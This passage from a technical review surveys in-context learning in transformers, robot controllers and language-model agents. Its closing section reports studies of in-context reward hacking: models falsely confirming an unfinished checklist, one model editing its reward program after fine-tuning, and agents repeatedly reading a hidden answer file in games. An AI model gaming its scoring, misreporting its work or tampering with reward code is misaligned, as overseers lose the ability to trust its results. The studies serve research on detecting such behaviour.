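where $c_e$ is the tool's cost, $\delta$ is slightly below 1, and $b_{e,y}$ is the updated set of probabilities after result $y$. $V$ is the value of the best next action, taking into account the calls and budget that remain. A short-sighted rival called the knowledge gradient replaces $V$ with the highest probability in $b_{e,y}$, as if the agent had to answer straight after the next result.

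A simplified case shows how the two differ. Four equally likely targets form two pairs. One tool reveals which pair contains the target, and each pair has a specialist tool that tells its two members apart. A "shortcut" tool names the right target 55 per cent of the time and each wrong one 15 per cent of the time. If the agent has two calls and calls carry no penalty, it should find the pair first, because the right specialist will then identify the target. But a guess based on the pair alone is right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the shortcut, so the knowledge gradient selects the shortcut. Even with the best possible second call, the agent is then right only 70 per cent of the time.

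In the actual tasks, the scores were much closer. The optimal policy averaged 0.770 and the knowledge gradient 0.716, so a good score would be weak evidence of which one a network resembled.

Wu and colleagues therefore generated 200,000 tasks and searched them for histories on which the candidate policies disagreed. The candidates also included a policy that reduces uncertainty the most per unit of cost, and one that fixes its sequence of tools in advance. They kept 4,096 histories for general comparisons and 1,024 on which the optimal policy and the knowledge gradient clearly favoured different actions. They fixed both sets before examining any trained network.

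A set of histories is algorithm-separating if every pair of candidate algorithms differs on it by at least some minimum distance. If that minimum is more than twice the network's distance from one candidate, no other candidate can be as close to the network. However, the search chose each history by the largest disagreement it produced between any two candidates, so it does not guarantee this separation for every pair.

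### How the reward changed the strategy

The group trained small transformers with reinforcement learning, without ever showing them the right action. Some networks received a reward only for the final answer. Others received a score at each step for apparent progress, measured by the increase in a checking program's confidence and certainty, with no credit for later progress. The group tested all these networks, and one trained to imitate the optimal policy, on the 1,024 histories.

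| Training signal | Agrees with the optimal policy | Agrees with the knowledge gradient | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| Immediate progress | 11.4% | 86.5% | 2.1% |
| Final outcome plus adjusted progress | 87.9% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| Imitation of the optimal policy | 93.4% | 4.3% | 2.3% |

The third row shows that intermediate rewards need not make a network short-sighted. In that condition, the reward at each step was

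$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})$$

where $r_t$ is the outcome reward, $h_t$ is the history after step $t$, and $\Phi$ measures progress, mainly through confidence in the best answer. Summed over a whole task, the progress terms cancel except for the starting value, because $\Phi$ is zero at the end. The network cannot gain anything overall by chasing progress, so the best actions stay the same.

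In another experiment, Wu's group kept a progress score and varied the discount factor, which sets how much credit an action receives for later progress. The networks matched the optimal policy on 6.9 per cent of the histories when later progress did not count, 49.0 per cent at a discount factor of 0.7, and 87.8 per cent at 0.95.

The networks trained on outcomes and on immediate progress seem to have differed in how they used the evidence, not in how well they kept track of it. Linear decoders recovered the correct probabilities of the targets about equally well from both. Reordering the evidence without changing those probabilities shifted the choice probabilities of both networks by only about 0.015 in total variation. (Chen's tests of decision-pretrained transformers had established that order mattered without showing by how much.)

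The most informative intervention increased the number of remaining calls from two to four without changing the evidence or the available actions. The optimal policy's choice probabilities shifted by 0.204, the outcome-trained network's by 0.187, and the progress-trained network's by 0.021. A network that ignored the future would not be expected to respond, so the 0.187 shift is good evidence that the outcome-trained network takes later calls into account. It does not show that the network calculates the whole tree of possible results, as the optimal program does.

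Wu and colleagues also trained transformers to imitate three known algorithms: the optimal tool policy, UCB and Q-learning. All three copies closely matched their algorithms on histories of lengths seen in training. On longer histories, the Q-learning copy's error grew by 0.051, compared with 0.013 for the tool policy and 0.010 for UCB. UCB's tallies and the tool policy's evidence for each target are sums, which attention can compute in parallel, whereas each Q-learning update depends on the results of earlier ones. The larger increase for Q-learning therefore fits the argument that a transformer's depth limits how many successive updates it can perform, though the experiment does not identify how the copies worked internally.

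### A pretrained language model and the limits of the test

To check whether the reward had the same effect in language, the group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model, on written versions of the tasks. They described the tools in words and numbers, gave everything invented names, and tested the frozen model on wordings it had not trained on. The outcome-trained model was 0.178 from the optimal policy and 0.245 from the knowledge gradient, while the progress-trained model was 0.277 and 0.153 from them, respectively. The closer strategy still depended on the reward, but the matches were much looser than in the small transformers, where the closest candidate was less than 0.05 away.

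When the researchers swapped the tool descriptions without changing what the tools did, returns collapsed and every model moved far from both candidates, so the models were using the descriptions. The swap does not test their strategy, because even a perfect reasoner would fail if it trusted the wrong descriptions. The task was also much easier than real tool use because it supplied exact probabilities and a fixed list of actions.

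Wu and colleagues stress that their method finds the closest policy on a list and cannot identify a unique internal algorithm. In their own results, adding a policy to the list changed the closest match. At a discount of 0.7, the small transformers were 0.118 from the knowledge gradient and 0.128 from the optimal policy, so with only the original four candidates the method would have labeled them short-sighted. A fifth candidate, which looks two calls ahead, was closer, at a distance of 0.077.

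This problem also arises when researchers look inside a network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined the standard methods for explaining networks by their internal parts and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. Fang and Rajan's explanation in terms of angles and tags may also have alternatives that nobody has thought to test.

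## Adaptation across houses, robot bodies and control tasks

Experiments with bandits and dark rooms provide little evidence about whether in-context learning works over longer periods or across more varied tasks. Since 2023, several groups have trained transformers that learn their way around a house over tens of thousands of steps, adjust to an unfamiliar robot body within seconds, or handle hundreds of simulated control tasks. These systems keep learning for longer than the early ones did, but they still adapt best when a new task differs from the training tasks only in ways that varied during training.

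### Finding things in an unfamiliar house

In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find small objects in simulated houses. In each episode, a robot with a head camera starts at a random place and has up to 500 steps to find an object such as an apple or a tuna can. The next episode has a new starting point and a randomly chosen target, but the house and the positions of its 22 or so objects stay the same. A program scatters the objects at random, so the network cannot rely on apples usually being in kitchens.

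The network trains on reward, as in RL², but a long context makes the usual training procedure slow. That procedure runs the agent with fixed weights until the context is full, then updates the weights and starts again. With 32 simulators and a context of 4,096 steps, each update takes about 131,000 steps. Agents for similar navigation tasks need roughly 50,000 updates, so training would take more than 6 billion steps. With a context of 64,000 steps, it would take about 100 billion.

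ReLIC instead updates the weights while the context is still filling up. In the main experiments it did so every 256 steps, so the first update used a context of 256 steps, the next 512, and so on. Each partial update trains the network only on the latest 256 actions, although the network also reads everything before them. A final update covers all 4,096 steps, and then the program clears the context. Because the weights keep changing, the network has to reprocess the whole context at every update, which takes more computation but no extra steps in the environment. In a test in smaller houses, removing the partial updates lowered first-episode success by about 40 percentage points and cut the improvement over later episodes from 25 points to 5.

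Elawady's group also changed the attention mechanism. Softmax attention has to distribute a total weight of one over the past, even if thousands of similar images contain nothing useful. In each layer, ReLIC adds a learned dummy entry that can absorb this weight. In the smaller houses, the agent reached 90 per cent success after 200 million steps with the dummy entry and less than 40 per cent without it.

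The main test used 12 houses that the agent had not trained in. Its success rate rose from 23 per cent in the first episode to 43 per cent after 15, and its routes became more direct. A transformer that could read only the current episode stayed at around 22 per cent. A recurrent RL² network and a Transformer-XL, the Adaptive Agent's type of memory, started near 10 per cent and did not improve. (The Transformer-XL could reach back only about 1,000 steps, because training became unstable with a longer memory.)

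Improvement also continued well beyond the training context length. An agent trained for a billion steps, still with 4,096-step contexts, passed 55 per cent success after 80 episodes, or 32,000 steps (almost an hour at ten steps per second). Another agent, trained with 64,000-step contexts, kept improving over 175 episodes, though Elawady and colleagues report this only as a curve.

The agent seems to build a searchable memory of the house. Its listed inputs are camera images, its own movements and the current goal, so it cannot be learning from rewards in its context. Some attention heads picked out earlier moments when the current target was in view. After 19 episodes, the agent could also find types of object that had not been targets before. Demonstrations also helped, although it had never trained on any. With 16 recordings of short routes to other objects in its context, its success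 rate was about 5 percentage points higher than after 16 episodes of its own. The recordings did not show the way to the new target, but they showed more of the house. Like the navigation network that Fang and Rajan examined, this agent learns facts about its surroundings and looks them up when it needs them.

This ability appeared late in training. At 157 million steps, the agent did no better in later episodes than in the first. Between 262 and 367 million steps, first-episode success rose by 2 points, while success after 15 episodes rose by 10. The researchers also had to create many object arrangements for their 37 training houses, because a network that can memorise the arrangements can succeed without using its context.

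### Reusing experience and balancing rewards

ReLIC discards its experience after training on it. In *AMAGO*, Grigsby, Fan and Zhu (2023) instead trained long-context transformers off-policy, on a store of past play that includes games by earlier versions of the agent. This gets more learning from each step, but such training is often unstable, particularly with discount factors above 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away has almost no influence at 0.99, the value used for the Adaptive Agent, but keeps 37 per cent of its full weight at 0.999.

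AMAGO makes the higher discount factor workable by training one transformer with several discount factors at once. Value estimates for the lower factors are easier to learn and can provide a useful training signal while those for the higher ones are still poor. Grigsby's group also edits the stored experience. If the agent had to visit three places in a maze and reached only the first, the program can replace the other two with places the agent did reach and recompute the rewards, which turns the failed attempt into a successful example of a different instruction.

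Another problem with training one agent on very different tasks is that their rewards may be on different scales, even though the tasks themselves are usually easy to tell apart. A robot arm facing a door, for example, receives quite different observations from one facing a button. Suppose the agent overestimates the value of two tasks by 10 per cent, and the true values are 1 and 1,000. The squared errors are 0.01 and 10,000, so almost all of the training effort goes into the second task.

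Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024), in *AMAGO-2*, reduced this imbalance without giving the agent any task labels. Their network sorts values into bins, spaced evenly on the scale

$$\text{symlog}(y) = \text{sign}(y)\,\ln(|y|+1)$$

On this scale, the two errors in the example are 0.05 and 0.10. The policy learns by imitating only the stored actions that the network rates above its own average, so an action that is 1,000 points better counts no more than one that is 1 point better.

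To test whether scale was the problem, the group trained agents on five video games, then repeated the training with one game's rewards multiplied by 100 and another's divided by 10. An agent trained with standard losses recovered most of its performance on the game with the inflated rewards but failed to improve on the other four. The new losses made the agent much less sensitive to the change.

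### One controller for many bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained a single walking controller on about 100,000 computer-generated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. The joints, masses and motor settings varied widely. The controller's context contains past states and actions, but no rewards or description of the body. Training followed the RL² method and took about 500 times as much computation as training a controller for one robot.

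The group then ran simulations on rough ground with ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, as a fraction of the maximum. TRON1, the hardest of the ten, is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

| Controller | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
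| Transformer with a description of the body but a short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Transformer trained on the same robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Practice helps little on average because LocoFormer does most of its adapting within the first attempt. It helps more on TRON1, which in one simulated example fell several times before walking steadily on the fourth attempt. In a harder simulation, with twice the range of physical variation used in training, robots of all four types stayed upright longer when they had more time to practise.

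Liu and colleagues also tracked the average activity in one layer while the controller ran four different humanoids. The activity was similar at first, but after five seconds it had separated into a distinct cluster for each body. This looks like task inference, in which the network identifies the body it is controlling. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody altered the activity to see whether the robot's walk would change.

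On real robots, LocoFormer adapted to several kinds of damage not seen in training. With one knee locked, a four-legged robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. Another robot switched to walking when the researchers locked its wheels and went back to rolling when they unlocked them. After the researchers cut off a robot's lower legs, it stepped on the spot until it began to swing its thighs widely, which took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's text and tens of seconds according to a caption. In the clearest case of learning from a fall, a robot balancing on two legs without powered ankles fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third.

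These accounts describe individual runs, and the paper gives no success rates for real hardware. A third attempt can go better by luck, so a useful control would be to clear the robot's memory after each fall. The simulations make it more believable that memory helped. The locked knee is also evidence that LocoFormer wasn't simply matching the robot to a body from training, which included no three-legged robots. But LocoFormer had trained under heavy disturbances, so it may have been combining reactions it had already learned.

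### From new settings to new tasks

The two Vintix models let us compare adaptation to small changes in a task with adaptation to entirely new tasks. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) applied algorithm distillation to 87 tasks from four simulation suites, which cover moving bodies, a robot arm, a pair of robot hands and industrial control. The training histories came from noise distillation, adapted to continuous actions by blending noise into each one. The model has about 300 million weights and receives no task label.

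The agent started with an empty context and improved over successive episodes on its training tasks. It reached 97 per cent of the demonstrator's score on tasks with moving bodies and 95 per cent on tasks with the robot arm. It still came close to the demonstrator when gravity changed by 10 per cent or the surroundings became more viscous, though it needed more episodes. In industrial control, settings outside the training range slightly lowered its final performance.

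New tasks were much harder. The model reached 47 per cent of the demonstrator's level when unlocking a door with the arm, but was no better than random at picking objects from a bin. With the two hands, it stayed at 31 per cent when opening a door inwards and did worse than random with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that it cannot yet handle substantially new tasks. Rewards do help the model, at least on familiar tasks, since a version trained without them did worse and improved more slowly on the arm tasks.

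The successor, *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), switched to a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million weights. It trained on 209 tasks from ten suites, with another 46 held out. Given 2,500 steps of a demonstration, it reached 102 per cent of the demonstrator's level on held-out driving tasks and 92 per cent on held-out tasks in heating and cooling buildings. Both sets were variations on the training tasks, with new road maps for driving and different weather for familiar types of building.

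Without demonstrations, the model did about as well as with them in eight of the ten suites. It did worse without them on the robot arm and the pair of hands, where the held-out tasks were new kinds of manipulation. The similar results in the eight suites do not show that trial and error can replace a demonstration, because the context may have added little in the seven suites where longer demonstrations brought no improvement.

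Polubarov and colleagues attribute the gap to limited exploration. The training data may contribute, because it comes from a demonstrator that already knows the task. In Lee's theory, this breaks the link to Thompson sampling. The model's range of likely actions narrowed as its context grew, which the group takes as a sign of posterior sampling. But any model that becomes more confident with more data would show the same narrowing, and Chen's tests of Bayesian inference are much stricter.

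### Copying a demonstration

When Vintix II has a demonstration in its context, it imitates it, and several robot systems from 2026 work similarly. The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) traces imitation and trial-and-error learning to different origins. In one-shot imitation, the agent infers what a demonstrator intended, while in meta-reinforcement learning it infers the task or its physics from outcomes.

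*Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners* (2026) presents TabAct, which controls robots with a network trained on generic numerical problems rather than robot data. A demonstration supplies examples of observations and actions, and the network predicts the action that goes with the robot's current observation. With its weights frozen, TabAct completed the demonstrated goal in 75.6 per cent of runs. On average, it also beat robot policies fine-tuned on the same demonstration. This is a strong imitation result, but it does not show that the network can learn from its own mistakes.

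*In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) gives general-purpose vision-language models a context that can include videos of people as well as the robot's own history. In trials with real robots, the human videos improved task completion even though they came with no record of the robot actions needed.

### Where adaptation weakens

| System | What changed in the test | What stayed familiar | Benefit of experience |
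|---|---|---|---|
| ReLIC | House and object positions | Robot and types of object | Large, over many episodes |
| LocoFormer | Body | Two- and four-legged designs, walking | Small on average, larger on TRON1 |
| Vintix | Gravity, viscosity, industrial settings | Bodies and goals | Large, sometimes slower |
| Vintix | Kind of manipulation | Arm or hands | Unreliable |
| AMAGO-2 | Layout and, in some cases, kind of instruction | Grid world and simple language | Small for most tasks |

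The last row refers to BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds with written instructions. Grigsby and colleagues trained on 50 of its task types, held out 18, and gave the agent two attempts at each layout. Only a few tasks benefited from the second attempt. The group's gains on the robot-arm suite came from its 45 training tasks, which Grigsby and colleagues consider too few for a network to learn how to adapt to a new kind of task. More tasks alone may not be enough, because agents in XLand-MiniGrid had a million training tasks and still struggled with types of goal omitted from training.

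The Vintix models have separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so they cannot attempt a task whose sensors and controls match none of these groups. One held-out task for the two hands scored zero for this reason. LocoFormer avoids the problem for walking robots by using one master list of joints that covers most designs.

A system can fail at a new task because its weights lack the necessary skill or because it doesn't discover when to use a skill it has. On the new manipulation tasks, Vintix II did better with a demonstration than without one, using the same weights, so at least part of its weakness there must come from poor exploration.

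## Language models that learn from rewards in their context

It is especially hard to separate what a pretrained language model's weights already contain from what the context adds, because the training text includes solved puzzles, game guides and textbook accounts of exploration. If the model gets better at a bandit, it may be learning payout rates from the rewards, identifying which familiar kind of problem it faces, or following a memorised description of UCB. Nobody can list every task in the training text, so researchers can rarely be sure that a test task is new to the model.

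### Learning categories from right and wrong

In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could learn to classify text from rewards alone. In one of their five tasks, the model reads a bank customer's question and assigns it to one of 77 categories. The only feedback it gets is whether it was right. The question, the model's answer and this feedback can go into the context for later questions.

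Keeping every past attempt in the context failed, but keeping only the correct ones worked well, provided the model's answers were random enough for it to try different categories. However, accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. The group reduced this instability by giving the model a new random sample of its past successes for each query, including each success with a probability of 0.1. With this method, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, rose from 6.2 to 72.2 per cent on the bank questions. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, larger models did much better, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

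A model can get a strong hint about which queries belong in a category from a name such as "calendar update". To remove the hint, the researchers replaced the names with meaningless labels such as "label5". Qwen and Llama still improved but reached lower accuracy. With one correct example per label at the start, the models came close to the accuracy they reached with a context full of correct examples. The initial examples alone were not enough, since Llama needed more than 3,000 queries to start improving on a task with 150 categories.

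The models could not have recalled the answers from pretraining, because the labels are meaningless and the link between a label and its category exists only in the context. They still needed their pretrained knowledge to recognise that two differently worded questions are about the same thing.

Rewards were essential. When Monea's group removed or inverted them, the models barely improved. Kwon's group found almost the opposite in the experiments described at the beginning of this report, so models' use of rewards clearly depends on the setup. In the successful versions of Monea's experiment, an ordinary program handled much of the task by discarding the wrong answers. This left a list of correct examples, which language models were already known to learn from. The models did badly when they had to use the wrong answers. A wrong guess among 77 categories gives little information because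 it leaves 76 possibilities, but it would not harm a competent learner.

### Scores for repeated attempts

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, had the model attempt the same problem many times and kept its failed attempts. Each new prompt contains the problem, as many earlier answers as fit, and a numerical score for each answer. In one version, the instructions alternate between asking for an answer different from all earlier ones and asking for the best answer based on the highest-scoring attempts. In another, the model chooses which of these two instructions to follow.

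The tasks included competition mathematics, creative writing and ScienceWorld, in which the model carries out science experiments. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 attempted 100 of these problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. It scored its own answers, and a separate program checked whether they were correct.

Song's group found that the method substantially outperformed picking the best of many independent answers, long step-by-step reasoning, and Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which the model writes criticism of its earlier attempts. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards or shortened the context. They call this a "duck test", reasoning that the process behaves as reinforcement learning should, so it probably is reinforcement learning.

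This test is too easy to pass, because a program that tries new answers and repeats the highest-scoring one would also improve with a longer context and fail without rewards. The model's instructions describe much of this program. When the model scores its own answers, it receives no outside information about the problem, so its gains must come from searching what it already knows. A harder test would check whether scores on one set of problems help the model solve different problems governed by the same hidden rule.

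### Training a language model on Frozen Lake

The other approach is to train the language model to learn from its context. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to estimate Q-values in Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The model receives the number of its current square but no map, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.

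The training data came from an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm playing 250 maps. Rentschler and Roberts shuffled the episodes for each map, so the model could not learn by imitating gradual progress, which is how models learn in algorithm distillation. Each map lasted 20 to 40 episodes before the next one began.

On 50 new maps with sides of three to five squares, the frozen model's success rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent within about 30 episodes. The model also improved on maps with sides of six or seven squares, which were larger than any in training, but did less well there.

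The success rate would have risen somewhat even if the model had learned nothing, because the researchers replaced its moves with random ones, all of them at first and then gradually fewer until the twentieth episode. The final success rate of 90 per cent is better evidence of learning, because a player with no information about the holes or the goal could hardly succeed so often.

Another test used ten maps, each with two paths that crossed. The context contained an example of each path, and the model had to start on one and switch to the other to reach the goal. It succeeded on all ten maps. It could therefore combine separate experiences, as Q-learning does, whereas Lengyel and Dayan's episodic control can only replay a stored episode. A planner that had remembered the squares could also combine the two paths.

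Rentschler and Roberts also report that the model adapts when the environment changes partway through, because it gives more weight to recent experience. Training had included many changes of map, so the model had already encountered this kind of change.

### Getting a language model to explore

When the Frozen Lake model failed, it had usually not explored the whole map. It avoided the holes but walked in loops until it ran out of moves, and it did badly without the random moves at the start. Monea's models also needed added randomness, and Song used instructions to tell the model when to try something new.

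Earlier bandit experiments had shown the same problem. Song and colleagues summarise work by Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) and several other groups as showing that language models often needed artificial help and still could not compete with standard bandit algorithms. Learning to predict text does not reward a model for giving up a good payout now to find a better one later. RL² provides that incentive by counting reward over a whole series of episodes.

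Training can give a language model the same incentive. Rentschler and Roberts found this in their other grid-world study, which used repeated maps, and Wu's group found it by rewarding only the final answer. Both studies tested models on small, artificial tasks that closely resembled the training tasks.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test of exploration, made up of small puzzle games. It was published in March 2026 by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks and competitions. At each turn, the player receives one or more grids of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of possible actions. The player isn't told what the actions do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things. In one game, small patterned tiles show which of their neighbours must match a reference colour and which must differ from it. Clicking a tile changes its colour, and in later levels one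 click changes several tiles at once.

Only completed levels count towards the score. Later levels have more weight, and using more actions than a human baseline lowers the score. A score of 100 per cent means completing every level of every game at least as efficiently as that baseline. The main results come from "semi-private" games that ARC Prize does not publish.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified result on the semi-private games as 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in its standard setup and 99.9 per cent in another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the results that ARC Prize released in December, gives the scores of three other models.

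| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | No score given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, the software also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. Keeping the reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent at its highest reasoning setting, and from 17.5 to 98.0 per cent at the "low" setting. The notes evidently left out much of what the model had worked out about each game.

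GPT-6 Astra also learned from very little experience. When its reasoning was kept, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public.

ARC Prize describes leading models as playing about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game's mechanics. A learner that slowly adjusted its value estimates would improve less abruptly and need many more attempts. GPT-6 Astra keeps notes on objects, rules and plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. It seems to form a hypothesis about the rules and plan with it, which is closer to task inference than to temporal-difference learning. But the notes may not show everything the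 network computes, and even ARC Prize cannot see the retained reasoning.

Because the test games are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have memorised their solutions. It may still recognise familiar elements, such as mazes, switches and matching colours. With training this broad, the model could solve a very wide range of new games through task inference alone. The games are also much simpler than most real work, since they have fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

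### Notes and searchable logs

The gap between the two setups shows how much a model with fixed weights depends on its memory. Past experience missing from the context cannot affect the next action. A file can hold far more than the context, but the model has to read its contents back into the context to use them.

Suppose a coding agent discovers that a program's tests fail unless a database is running. It writes a note about this, which the surrounding software saves. The next day, the agent starts with an empty context. If the software inserts the note into the context, or the agent finds it by searching for "tests fail", the agent can start the database before running the tests. It has then carried something it learned by trial and error into a new session without any change to its weights.

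*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) gives a persistent assistant explicit rules for what to save. The assistant keeps lasting facts about the user, reusable procedures and the results of tasks, and leaves out general knowledge and passing conversation. It can later search these notes for a word or pattern.

It is often impossible to know in advance which details will matter. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, therefore save everything. Their system, GrepMem, adds every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the context is nearly full, the model writes a summary and continues from the original task and that summary. From then on, it can search the complete file for any text pattern, and the matching lines enter its context. (The name comes from grep, a standard text-search command.)

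The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B separately with each of several memory methods, using a context of 32,768 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). In two of the tests, the model read between 33,000 and 968,000 tokens of records and received the questions only afterwards. In another, it had to research three questions in one run.

| Memory method | Exact values | Service logs | Three research questions |
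|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding old tool results | 20.7% | 6.6% | 34.8% |
| Summary only | 13.9% | 6.6% | 38.1% |
| Notepad, archive and message search | 99.9% | 50.0% | 39.9% |
| GrepMem | 97.4% | 95.3% | 46.9% |

The first two tests require exact details, which summaries tend to lose. GrepMem can also count matching lines, which probably helped with the logs, where some questions require counting. On questions about causes and changes in a recorded sequence of events, GrepMem was less than one percentage point better than summaries and used 2.3 times as many tokens.

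GrepMem's lead on the research questions is less certain. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 40.9 per cent and the summary-only model scored 45.2 per cent. Training raised GrepMem's score and lowered the summary-only model's, but the published error margins do not cover differences between training runs.

These tests measure recall within one long run, not whether an agent improves at a task from one session to the next or learns from rewards. The same file could support both if the agent recorded what worked and later searched it for the right words. To choose those words, the agent would have to recognise that its new problem resembles the old one.

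A similar method has already helped with ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's paper prize with a system that gives the model a complete record of its observations and actions, which it can search with code.

### Rewriting the software around the model

An agent can also store what it has learned in its harness, the software that manages its observations, memory and tools. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested whether improvements to a harness carry over to new games. Each model wrote its own harness for ARC-AGI-3 and played five public games with it. It then received the scores and records of play and could revise any part of the code. After a second round of play and revision, the researchers compared all three versions of the harness on 20 public games that had not been used for feedback.

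They repeated this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning setting. On average, the two revisions raised scores by 8.42 points on the five games used for feedback but only 2.80 on the others. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be zero. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses improved on the other games and 12 got worse.

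Some of the largest changes involved memory. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score from 29.24 to 53.56 by revising how the harness handled memory, observations and the number of actions. In another, it replaced a continuing chain of responses with separate calls and a limited set of notes. This cut the cost per game from $31.39 to $7.18, but the score fell from 43.95 to 21.99.

Harnesses written by GPT-6 Astra scored between 92.6 and 97.6, so the average result does not mean that models build poor harnesses. Weaker models had more room to improve. Claude Opus 5 averaged 39.95 with its own final harnesses but reached 100 with one developed under human direction. The comparison is not quite fair, because the developers of that harness used all the public games to choose between versions. The games may also have been in some models' training data.

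The models could have kept an earlier version of their code, but none did. Every revision added or removed at least 84 lines. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated that keeping the version that scored best on the five feedback games would have raised the average gain on the other games from 2.80 to 4.53 points and cut the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to 5. They chose this rule after the results were in, so it still needs to be tested on new runs.

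## Language-model agents that learn to exploit their scoring

An agent that learns to raise its score will do so even if the score is a poor measure of what its designers wanted. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service agent that keeps a record of past conversations. Refunds coincide with good ratings in that record, so the agent starts offering refunds to customers who have not asked for them.

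Agents can learn to exploit their scoring through ordinary training, which changes their weights, but they can also learn it from their context while the weights stay fixed. The agent first attempts the task honestly and gets a low score, and both the attempt and the score are in its context when it tries again. After a few rounds it may try a shortcut, and if the score jumps, the context now contains a shortcut that works. This is called in-context reward hacking, a term that *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) traces to Pan and colleagues (2024).

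### Retrying until the score rises

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of four OpenAI models: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview. The test used five tasks, adapted from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, in which only bad behaviour earns a high score. The mildest task rewards the model for agreeing with a user's philosophical views, and another rewards it for praising poor poetry. Two tasks reward it for falsely reporting that a checklist is complete. The most serious rewards it for changing the program that computes its reward.

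The main results come from the harder checklist task. A user about to launch an expensive experiment asks the model to confirm that everything on a checklist was done. Some items were the model's job, and it has not done them. Reporting that the list is complete scores 1, and anything else scores −1. After a score of −1, the model must reflect on how to do better, then try again with its earlier attempts and reflections in the context. The series ends when the model first scores 1.

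GPT-4o mini failed in all 10,240 of its single attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in 0.2 per cent of its single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1 per cent. With feedback and retries, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 2 per cent of 512 series of attempts, and the highest rate among the other models was 97 per cent.

Extra attempts alone cannot explain this, so something in the earlier attempts must have changed the later ones. GPT-4o mini never succeeded in 10,240 independent attempts, so its true success rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a series of ten independent attempts would succeed less than 0.3 per cent of the time. At o1-mini's rate of 1.1 per cent, a 97 per cent chance of at least one success would take more than 300 independent attempts.

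The models may not have been responding to the score itself. McKee-Reid and colleagues always gave them a low score together with a request to reflect, and did not test either one alone. A model that knew only that its honest answer was unacceptable might have behaved the same way. The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks offer no honest way to earn a high score, whereas in most real tasks an agent could respond to a low score by doing better work.

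None of the models changed the reward program during these retries. GPT-4o mini did so, very rarely, after the researchers fine-tuned it on successful attempts from the easier tasks. Tampering appeared in two of three training runs when the successes came from repeated attempts with feedback, and in none when they came from single attempts. These runs were small, but they suggest that an exploit found in context can affect the weights if developers later train on the transcripts.

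### Ten games with one memory

Each series stopped at the first success, so the experiment could not show whether a model would use its exploit again. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, using text games in which they had planted shortcuts. A program records every use of a shortcut, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour from a transcript.

One of the games was Wordle, in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right. The agent could also browse a simulated file system, where one file contained the answer. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten games, with memory of all earlier games in the run.

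Models often played several games, winning some and losing some, before their first exploit. Once a model had read the answer file, it almost always read it again in later games. Roth and colleagues call this behaviour "addictive".

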